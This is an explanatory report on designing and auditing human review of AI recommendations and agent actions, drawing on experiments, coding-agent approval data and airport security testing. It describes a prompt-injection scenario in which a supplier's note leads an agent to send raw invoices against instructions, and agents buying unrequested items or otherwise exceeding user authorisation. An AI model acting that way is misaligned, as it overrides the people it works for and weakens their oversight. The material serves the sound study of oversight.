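The covariance is positive if the checker tends to miss mistakes in the same kinds of case where the system makes them. Suppose officers would miss 40% of mistakes that fell at random among the files. With no covariance, 5% × 40% = 2% of decisions would be wrong, or 20 a week. If the system makes most of its mistakes on blurred payslips, and officers misread those too, more than 20 mistakes a week get through. Ghanem argues that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. Judgment-first review removes that influence,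 but blurred payslips remain hard for both the officers and the system.

Designs that make people think before they accept an answer are called *cognitive forcing functions*. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three such designs with 199 online participants. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, had to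 click to see it, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

| | Found the right ingredient, all questions | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the catch rate, though people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so participants must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that their accuracy on those questions was about 67% with forcing and 72% without it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise notes that forcing reduced reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions. If the same happened in the housing office, where only one recommendation in 20 is wrong, forcing would remove about 10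 mistakes a week and add nearly 50. This estimate is rough, but it shows why a higher catch rate isn't enough to justify a design.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judgment-first review over a delay. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A team that chooses the interface users prefer may therefore choose the one with which users miss the most errors. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy demanding thought, even though they were the ones who liked forcing less than the simpler designs.

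Later results are mixed. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues reported a trial with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing to an answer apparently made them more reluctant to change it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. But *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

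The case for judgment-first review is therefore stronger when a decision needs a person's own view than when the only aim is to reduce errors. It also leaves a record of what the officer thought before seeing the machine's answer. If it takes two extra minutes per file, it adds 33 hours of work a week when used for all 1,000 applications, but only two hours when used just for the 60 refusals for unsuitability.

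### Showing evidence without a verdict

Software can also help a reviewer without recommending anything. The housing office's screen could show the applicant's income beside the legal ceiling, with a link to the payslip it came from, and leave the conclusion to the officer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that even forcing designs center on a recommendation, because they explain only the machine's decision. It proposes helping people to test their own hypotheses. An officer who suspects that an applicant's high income is seasonal could then look for evidence for and against that hypothesis. An explanation of why the software recommended "refuse" might never mention that evidence.

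Explanations help only if people can check them easily. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies of 731 participants in total, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A link to the relevant line of a payslip meets that condition, but a page of fluent reasoning may not, because the officer would have to read the whole file to find out what it left out.

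In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested a screen of this kind with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, such as reading documents and sending email. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying the raw invoices into a file and asking for permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless on its own. Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

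| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

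The last screen stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, but not that sending it would break the user's instructions. Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. Putting the facts together may have helped further, but after adjustment the data are consistent with anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The two fullest screens took at least twice as long as the short description and were more demanding to use. They also led people to reject more legitimate requests, perhaps partly because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious.

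A statement of consequences also omits any that the software fails to find. In a separate test, the monitoring software detected 89% of violations, so a reviewer who relied on its statements would have no warning of the other 11%.

### Buttons, defaults and reasons

If the screen opens with "refuse" already selected, an officer can refuse someone just by moving on to the next file. In a 2003 experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors. When the preset answer was no, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% when it was yes and 79% when they had to choose with no preset. Leaving both options unselected adds one click per file. Removing the "approve all" button adds more work, because officers must then open every file, but keeping it lets them sign refusals in batches, as Cigna's doctors did.

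Officers will also notice if disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, as the participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment did. The UK Home Office's IPIC tool recommends immigration cases for decisions or enforcement action, including deportation. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool, and its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, although wrongly accepting a recommendation to deport someone probably does more harm than wrongly rejecting one.

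Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a related tool in August 2025 (*Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). It suspects that targets and backlogs encourage officials to accept recommendations. The Home Office says, in a statement quoted in an ICO decision notice, that staff may accept or reject any recommendation and have no targets for either. Both accounts could be true, since a target for the number of cases completed would encourage officials to give the quicker answer even if they had no target for acceptances. Lawyers quoted by Privacy International report that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. This evidence doesn't show how often officials accept wrong recommendations, but the design gives them a reason to do so.

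The simplest remedy is to have officers fill in the same form whether they agree or disagree with the system, naming the fact that settled the case and marking the page where it appears. At a minute each, giving reasons for about 950 agreements takes 16 hours a week. Requiring no reasons for either answer would also be even-handed, but a refused applicant would then have nothing to dispute. Officers may start pasting in the same sentence every time, so marking the page matters more than the wording, because it at least requires them to open the document.

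### Sending only some cases to people

A team that can't do this for every file will want software to pick out the files that need a person. Many systems use a confidence score and send a case to a reviewer when the score falls below a threshold. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how arbitrary the result can be. Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight different setups. The setups were almost equally accurate (68.2% to 70.3%), but a threshold of 0.99 would have sent 0.9% of answers to a person with one setup and 41.0% with another.

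In the housing office, that would be the difference between reviewing 9 files a week and 410. If each file takes 12 minutes, the review would take about two hours a week or 82 hours. Part of the reason was that in some setups the software took the score before the model gave its final answer. A careful engineer could correct that, but an office that buys a finished product may not know how the supplier calculates its scores.

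Another method is to run several versions of a system and send a person the cases on which they disagree. In Yorke's experiment, all eight setups agreed on about 908 questions, but on 191 of these their answer differed from the human coders'. Those 191 were more than half of the main setup's errors, and a reviewer who saw only the disputed questions would have missed them all. The coders may have been wrong about some, since the topic of a question can be a matter of opinion. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but Ghanem cites research finding that their mistakes are also more alike, which would make disagreement a worse guide to which cases need review.

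Choosing cases by what is at stake is safer. If the housing office sends every refusal to a person, the system's confidence has no effect on who gets a review. Reviewers will also find a mistake in one file out of 10, compared with one in 20 when they read everything, which may help them stay attentive. But nobody will read the approvals, 20 of which are wrong. Reading a random sample of them would let the office estimate how many mistakes it is accepting.

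### How often people approve what AI agents ask

Much of the recent evidence on human approval comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's computer. Many ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives a figure of 97%.

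Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so people might be more careful when their own files are at risk. Even so, the decline suggests that each extra request makes people less careful with the next.

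When nearly every approval request is harmless, people gain little from reading them carefully, and each one interrupts their work. Gomes and McPeak, writing about the coding tool Cursor, observe that people stop reading properly after enough repeated requests. The requests can also be hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most products show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

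Many users respond by turning approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval had played a part in 80. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced users do so more often but also interrupt the agent more. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users have changed from acting as a gate to acting as a switch.

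In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against designing software to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, because a person who has approved the same kind of action 40 times may just be tired.

### Asking only at the steps that matter

An agent can ask for approval less often by not asking about steps that a person could easily undo. Ghanem suggests five criteria for how much a system may do without a person: how serious the consequences are, whether anyone can reverse them, how quickly someone must act, whether anyone can verify the result, and whether an attacker might interfere. By these criteria, an agent can read a file without approval but needs approval to delete a company's only copy of its records. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing clearly whether an action is reversible.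 They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, since an agent may respond to a refused command by trying another with the same effect.

A person can also approve a whole plan. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan because they want a different feature, so the gap does not directly measure attention. But the agent may later do something the approved plan did not mention. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during a task rather than only at the end.

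Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions by risk. Reading files and editing them inside the user's project need no check, because the user can review and undo the edits. A second AI model checks all other actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the person. The second model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded what the user had authorised, it missed 17%, usually because it identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to.

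Anthropic sells the product and ran these tests itself, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is too large to dismiss. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Auto mode makes agents safer mostly by replacing the person's approval, so an organization that has promised that a person decides could not use it to keep that promise. It could give reviewers more time for reserved decisions by handling routine requests. But the evidence so far suggests that fewer requests would not be enough, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

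Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a case where fewer approval requests led to worse results. Yan asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or rejected every action. For the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and asked participants about the rest. People in the third group first set their own rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

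| Arrangement | Average number of requests | Unwanted actions blocked | Unwanted actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| AI model screens the actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. The last column partly reflects who was asked, because anyone who chose "never" did not see those actions again. That can't explain why the people who set rules blocked fewer unwanted actions overall. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment did not test this.

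People in Yan's first group also did far better than Anthropic's testers, although they had to answer every request. They read plain descriptions of each action, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted, while the testers faced one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. The comparison is loose because the tasks were so different, but it suggests that the number of requests matters less than how clear they are and how often one should be refused.

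### Time for each case

None of these designs works if reviewers have no time to use them. Suppose a proper review in the housing office takes 12 minutes. The number of reviewers the office needs is

cases per week × minutes per case ÷ (60 × reviewing hours per person).

Reviewing 1,000 cases a week at 12 minutes each takes 200 hours. After meetings, training and phone calls, an officer may have 30 hours a week for reviewing, so the office needs about seven reviewers. Together they would have 210 hours, 10 more than they need. If one goes on holiday, the other six would leave 100 of that week's cases unreviewed.

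Two reviewers have 60 hours between them, which allows 3.6 minutes a case. That may be enough to read the recommendation and glance at one document. If they reviewed only the 300 refusals, they could spend 12 minutes on each.

A team also has to decide what happens when more files arrive than its reviewers can review properly. If the software holds each file until someone has reviewed it properly, two reviewers finish 300 a week and the queue grows by 700. Applicants wait longer, but managers can see that they have too few staff. If the reviewers speed up to 3.6 minutes per file, the office appears to be keeping up, and nobody outside the review team can see that the reviews have become less thorough. The office should set a minimum review time when it plans its staffing and report the size of the queue to whoever controls the budget.

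Overworked reviewers may also hand their reviews to another machine. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, mentions a news report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

### Authority to disagree

A productivity target that only counts completed files can penalize officers for disagreeing with recommendations. Suppose agreeing with a recommendation takes 12 minutes, and overriding it takes 30 because the officer has to write a report and get a manager's signature. In a six-hour day, an officer who agrees with every recommendation completes 30 files. One who finds and overrides two mistakes completes 27, and looks 10% less productive for doing the job properly.

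The office could give officers extra time for each override, or stop setting individual targets for speed. In an experiment Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, students monitored a simulated flight with an automated aid. Students whom the researchers held accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors caused by relying on the aid. Paying bonuses is a less certain remedy, judging by Beck and colleagues' experiment.

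An override should also take effect without a manager's approval. A manager checking officers' work can review the same proportion of agreements as of overrides, so that disagreeing with the system does not attract extra attention. McClune, in an opinion piece, complains that the EU's AI Act requires someone who can override a system, while workplaces penalise that person. An officer who expects a bad appraisal for overriding the system will probably do so less often. The Platform Work Directive addresses this more directly by protecting reviewers.

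Reviewers also need practical powers. They should be able to open the full file from the same screen as the summary, and to telephone the applicant. If the file is in a different system with a separate login, officers in a hurry will rely on the summary. Training has to cover information the system doesn't have, such as a change of job last week. The trial with doctors in Pakistan showed that a general course on AI is not enough. Practising on real files and seeing the right answer afterwards is more promising, and may also slow the loss of skill that comes with years of relying on a machine.

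### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside, the person absorbs the blame and protects the system and the company behind it.

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. US accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and for failing to guard against drivers becoming complacent. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver could probably have prevented the death by watching the road,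 but Uber had given one person a long and monotonous monitoring task, which people are known to do badly.

Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta has proposed a way to decide when such a person should be liable for damages. The abstract, published in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), compares the law of Spain and France and sets out four conditions of effective human control:

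- access to the relevant information;
- a working understanding of the system;
- a real possibility of contradicting it;
- effective power to intervene.

Silva Urdaneta also asks whether the person actually used this control. Good records can help prove these things, but they are not themselves a condition of control. A housing officer with 3.6 minutes per file, no access to the payslips and a manager who reverses overrides would fail at least three of the four conditions, even if the officer signed every letter.

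Poor oversight does not by itself make anyone liable, because the claimant must still show that it caused the harm. This can be hard when nobody knows whether a careful officer would have noticed the mistake. Silva Urdaneta suggests that courts could sometimes use the doctrine of *loss of chance*, which compensates people for losing an opportunity to avoid harm. If a proper review would have had a 60% chance of catching the mistake, a refused applicant might recover part of the loss.

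Liability also does not pass automatically to the employer or the software supplier when the reviewer lacked control. A court has to find out who controlled the conditions that mattered. In the housing office, that might be the manager who gave two people 1,000 files, or the supplier who delivered the screen with "refuse" already selected. It would be the officer if the officer had the file, the time and the authority but signed without reading.

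## Checking that review is genuine

Once a letter has gone out, it is hard to establish whether the officer who signed it had read the file. When the system's recommendation is right, an officer who read the file and agreed leaves the same record as one who approved without reading. Their records can differ only when the recommendation is wrong, and the office doesn't know which recommendations are wrong.

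Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers have mostly evaluated oversight in simulated conditions, so an organisation can't assume from published results that its own reviewers review properly. It has to check, and most of its existing records are more useful for detecting a bad review than for confirming a good one.

### Signatures, time and documents opened

A signature shows who approved a decision and is answerable for it, but not whether that person knew anything about the case.

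A very short time spent on a case can show that the officer did not review it properly, as it did at Cigna. A long time is weak evidence of a proper review, because the officer may have left the file open while doing something else. Faster review is not always worse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies in which a new screen design helped people find errors in an AI agent's work more quickly, with no meaningful change in their accuracy. A manager can learn more from how much the times vary than from their average. An officer who reads the files will usually need longer for a self-employed applicant with three bank accounts than for a pensioner with one, so identical times for both are a reason to look further.

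A log of the documents an officer opened has similar limits. If the right answer depended on a doctor's letter that the officer never opened, the officer probably didn't take it into account. But an officer who opened the letter may not have read it. The log is most useful to an auditor who first works out which document settles the case and then checks whether the officer opened it.

### Reasons and interviews

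Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people who use AI for high-stakes decisions write a justification in their own words. But AI can now draft a plausible justification for any file, so a good one no longer proves that a person thought of the reasons in it. A justification still counts against the reviewer if, for example, it contradicts the file or contains a sentence that appears in 200 cases.

Reasons also help the person they concern. Contestability gives the example of a job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" and so has nothing to investigate. If told that the employer counted four months of relevant experience against a required twelve, the applicant could dispute the count. Thornhill's comment also distinguishes the factors that produced a system's output from the organisation's reasons for acting on it. If an officer's notes only ever repeat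 the system's factors, the officer may not be adding anything.

In an interview, a manager can take a file from last week, hide the recommendation, and ask the officer what they would decide and which fact would change their mind. The manager may also learn things that logs don't show, such as that officers expect trouble if they override too often. But people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in what they did. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. An officer's confidence is equally weak evidence that their review was genuine. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* found that its new design made people more confident without making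 them meaningfully more accurate.

### Two officers with the same file

The office can also give the same files to two officers, who decide separately. Their agreement rate is misleading when most recommendations are right. Two officers who each override 59 files in 1,000 at random still agree on 89% of them, because both approve nearly every file. Two careful officers, each with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, agree on about 95%.

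Comparing only their overrides separates the two pairs much more clearly. Of the 59 files that one careful officer overrides, the other will override about 32. The random officers will have only three or four overrides in common. This calculation assumes the careful officers make their mistakes independently. But officers who trained together may override the same files because they share a prejudice or a misreading of the rules. The comparison is worthless if the second officer can see the first one's decision. It also works poorly for refusals on grounds of unsuitability, where careful officers may well disagree.

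### What an override rate can prove

Reviewers can have a healthy override rate without exercising any judgment. Those who catch 80% of wrong recommendations and mistakenly reject 2% of correct ones override 59 of the week's 1,000 recommendations, 40 rightly and 19 wrongly. Someone who reverses 59 files at random has the same override rate, but catches only about 3 of the 50 wrong recommendations and overturns 56 correct ones. That leaves the office with 103 wrong decisions, compared with 29 after careful review and 50 with no review at all.

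A very low rate is more informative. As with the Polish clerks, reviewers can't have corrected more mistakes than they made overrides:

highest possible catch rate = overrides ÷ wrong recommendations.

If the office's reviewers override five recommendations in a week, they catch at most five of the 50 wrong ones, or 10%, even if every override is right. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing. That is fair once the person has seen enough cases. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, a reviewer has a 36% chance of seeing no mistakes in 20 files, but less than a 1% chance in 100. If only one in 200 is wrong, even a conscientious reviewer will more likely than not find no mistakes in 100 files.

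To use this limit, the office needs to know roughly how many recommendations are wrong. It can have experienced officers decide a random sample of files without seeing the recommendations. If they disagree with the system on 10 files out of 200 and turn out to be right, the best estimate is 50 mistakes a week, but the true number could plausibly be from 27 to 90. Even with 27 mistakes, five overrides would mean that reviewers caught at most 18% of them. At 12 minutes a file, the sample takes 40 hours, which the office could spread over three months.

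A second officer can also reread the overrides. This takes about 12 hours for 59 files and exposes the random reviewer, since only 3 of that person's overrides were justified, compared with 40 of the careful reviewers', but it won't reveal the mistakes that reviewers missed.

### Ability and suspicion

Two reviewers can differ in how well they tell wrong recommendations from correct ones, and also in how readily they override when unsure. Psychologists separate these using *signal detection theory*, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies to people who monitor AI systems. Ability is called *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"):

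d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle: z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(2%) is −2.05. The careful reviewers therefore have a d′ of 0.84 + 2.05, or about 2.9. The random reviewer reverses 5.9% of both wrong and correct recommendations, so d′ is 0. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) defines a d′ of 0 as being unable to tell signal from noise.

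| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Overrides | d′ | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 2% | 59 | 2.9 | 29 |
| Random | 5.9% | 5.9% | 59 | 0 | 103 |
| As able as the careful one, but more suspicious | 89% | 5% | 92 | 2.9 | 53 |
| As able as the careful one, but slower to override | 67% | 0.7% | 40 | 2.9 | 23 |

The suspicious reviewer catches the most mistakes but leaves 53 wrong decisions, slightly more than the 50 the office would have with no review. A high d′ therefore shows that someone is exercising judgment, but not that the review reduces errors. That also depends on how much evidence the reviewer wants before overriding. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to tests of how well people check AI output, gives a formula for the best threshold. If only the harm of mistakes counts, it is

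(correct recommendations ÷ wrong recommendations) × (harm of reversing a correct one ÷ harm of missing a wrong one).

If 950 recommendations are correct and 50 are wrong, and all mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 19. The reviewer should override a recommendation only after finding evidence that is at least 19 times as likely to appear when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. The reviewer in the last row follows this rule.

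The answer changes if a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful approval. For the 300 recommended refusals, of which 30 are wrong, the threshold falls to 1.8, so a modest doubt is enough to overturn one. For the 700 recommended approvals, of which 20 are wrong, it rises to 170. An officer who often overturns refusals and almost never overturns approvals may therefore be using good judgment, but a manager who looked only at the overturn rate for both combined wouldn't see it.

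The formula for d′ can fail with small samples. A reviewer who catches five mistakes out of five has a catch rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds half a catch and one case, which gives 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. The formula also assumes that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve for both correct and wrong recommendations, which is only roughly true of housing files. A low d′ doesn't identify who is at fault, since an officer can't notice a payslip that the screen doesn't show. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes whether the relevant cues are accessible from whether the person can detect them.

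### Planting cases with known answers

The most direct way to measure the catch rate is with *seeded cases*, test cases with a known wrong recommendation that the office mixes in with real ones. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI developers report what share of AI agents' deliberately flawed proposals senior staff override, as a sign of whether those staff judge for themselves. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was a test of this kind, though it used paid testers.

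The housing office could prepare 40 cases based on the system's past mistakes, such as those found on appeal. Two experienced officers from outside the review team should agree on the right answer to each. The office could then add four cases a week for ten weeks, which would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 5% to about 5.4%. Reviewers are unlikely to notice that change. Adding all 40 in one week would raise the share to 8.7%, and reviewers who keep finding mistakes may start checking more carefully than usual.

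If reviewers catch 32 of the 40, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 65% to 90%. True rates in this range are reasonably compatible with the result. The whole range is above 38%, the level at which review starts to reduce total errors if the false-alarm rate is 2%. So the office has good evidence that its review is worth having, though not that it is excellent. If reviewers had caught only 14, the interval would be 22% to 50%, and the office couldn't tell whether review was helping. If they had caught 80 out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 71% and 87%.

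A test that uses only wrong recommendations can't measure how often reviewers reject correct ones, since someone who reversed every recommendation would catch all 40. The office can estimate this false-alarm rate by rereading the real overrides. It should also find out why reviewers missed eight of the 40. If six of those eight involved a document in a separate computer system, the office should change the screen before it retrains the staff.

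Planted mistakes may also be easier to find than the system's own. Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the system's own mistakes that a checker misses by the share of independently planted ones that the checker misses. If officers missed 20% of the planted mistakes, and rereading shows that they missed 10 of 20 real ones, the ratio is 2.5. A ratio so far above 1 suggests that officers miss the same things as the system, or that the planted mistakes were too obvious. In either case, the 80% of planted mistakes that officers caught would overestimate the share of real ones they catch.

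### Fake threats at airports

Airport security has long used this kind of test. *Threat image projection* adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the software immediately shows whether it had added a fake. If it hadn't, someone needs to search the bag. Real bombs are so rare that screeners would otherwise almost never see one, and people are worse at spotting things that seldom appear. The fakes therefore give screeners practice and feedback as well as measuring their performance. Housing officers, who seldom learn that they have wrongly refused someone, could benefit in the same way.

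Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Fakes appeared on 2.9% of bags. They found that about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners and the rest is chance. Experts recommend at least 0.8, and ideally over 0.9, when a score has consequences for the individual. By the formula the researchers used, reaching 0.8 would take roughly 170 tests per screener, and reaching 0.9 would take roughly 390.

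A housing office with seven reviewers and four seeded cases a week would need more than three years to give each reviewer 100 cases. The office can use results from 40 cases to judge how the team is doing, but a reviewer who caught three out of six may have been unlucky, so it would be unfair to discipline them on that evidence.

In nearly 1,200 covert tests, the airport sent people through with real prohibited items. Screeners who did better on the fakes were also more likely to stop these people. An earlier analysis by other researchers found only a modest link in one data set and none in another, so this result strengthens the case for seeded tests but doesn't settle it.

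The main weakness is that many of the images are unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, either because the software had placed the object oddly or because no terrorist would hide it there, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of threats among loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8% of threats inside bags. Unrealistic threats are generally easier to find, so Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the scores probably overstate how well screeners detect real ones. They recommend putting more of the fakes in bags but keeping some in trays, so that screeners don't learn to ignore trays.

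### Protecting applicants and keeping the tests hidden

Airports use two kinds of fake image: one adds a threat to the image of a real passenger's bag, and the other is a complete stored image of a bag that isn't there. Similarly, the housing office can alter a real case or present a complete stored one.

The office could attach a deliberately wrong recommendation to a real application. The file is then entirely realistic, but the applicant could be wrongly refused if the officer misses the mistake. The software must therefore hold the letter until someone has decided the case again without the planted error. Airport screeners likewise have to re-examine the real bag after each fake threat. The applicant waits a little longer, so the office should not use urgent cases.

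The other option is a complete invented application, or an old one with the personal details changed. No real applicant is at risk, but an officer who does the job properly may phone the applicant and find that the number doesn't work. The office would need to have somebody answer the phone, or limit invented files to decisions that need no call. Airports have the same problem with complete stored images, which they can use only where screeners can't see the actual bags.

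When officers miss a test case, they may have made the same mistake with real applicants. For example, if they overlook most of the seeded cases with blurred payslips, the office should reopen its recent refusals that involved blurred payslips.

Reviewers will look for signs that a case is a test. They may notice that test applicants have no previous correspondence, that the same bank statement keeps turning up, or that test files always arrive on Mondays. They will also talk to each other. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), the detailed rules on aviation security, deals with several of these problems in a version that also applies in the UK:

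- the screener gets no hint that a fake is coming, and a message only after responding or missing it;
- the system should not show a screener the same complete bag image twice within 12 months;
- the system can store each screener's results for at least 12 months;
- the authorities regularly check that the images are realistic and up to date.

The office should tell its officers that it tests them, but not when or with which cases. If it also trains them on known-wrong cases, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, the training files must be different from the hidden test files.

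Comparing officers' catch rates on seeded cases and real files can help show whether they have learned to recognise the tests. Suppose they catch 80% of seeded cases but make only 12 overrides a week on real files. If those files contain about 50 mistakes a week, the officers catch at most 24% of them. Either the seeded cases are much easier, or the officers can tell which cases are seeded.

### Who should check

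The employer has the files, the logs and daily contact with reviewers, so it can check most often and at the lowest cost. It also has the most to gain from a good result. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) learned this from its own covert tests, in which people carry prohibited items through checkpoints. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse than in earlier tests by local TSA staff, according to *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), testimony from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The TSA had already suspected that local staff were failing to keep the tests secret. A later GAO statement, also titled *Aviation Security*, draws on a 2019 report and describes the TSA moving its covert tests from the department that runs the checkpoints to its inspection department.

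Grover also found that nearly 14% of airports submitted no results from their fake X-ray threats in the 2013 financial year. The TSA attributed much of the missing data to new X-ray machines with incompatible software, on which the tests had been switched off. It had no routine way of finding out which airports had failed to report. An auditor should therefore treat months with missing results as a finding in themselves.

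Companies that develop AI have put more effort into testing their automated monitors than into testing the human reviewers behind them. Pistillo and colleagues report that outside testers have planted failures to see what the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI miss, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

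| Who checks | What they are well placed to find | Records they need |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Sudden changes, overloaded reviewers, faults in the screen | Times, overrides, reasons, results of seeded cases |
| Outside auditor | Inflated scores and tests that are too easy | The same records in raw form, and permission to plant cases |
| Regulator | Poor review that an employer hides or several employers share | The auditor's results, and power to demand files and interview staff |
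| Affected person | Facts that everybody else missed | The reasons, the evidence and the system's part in the decision |

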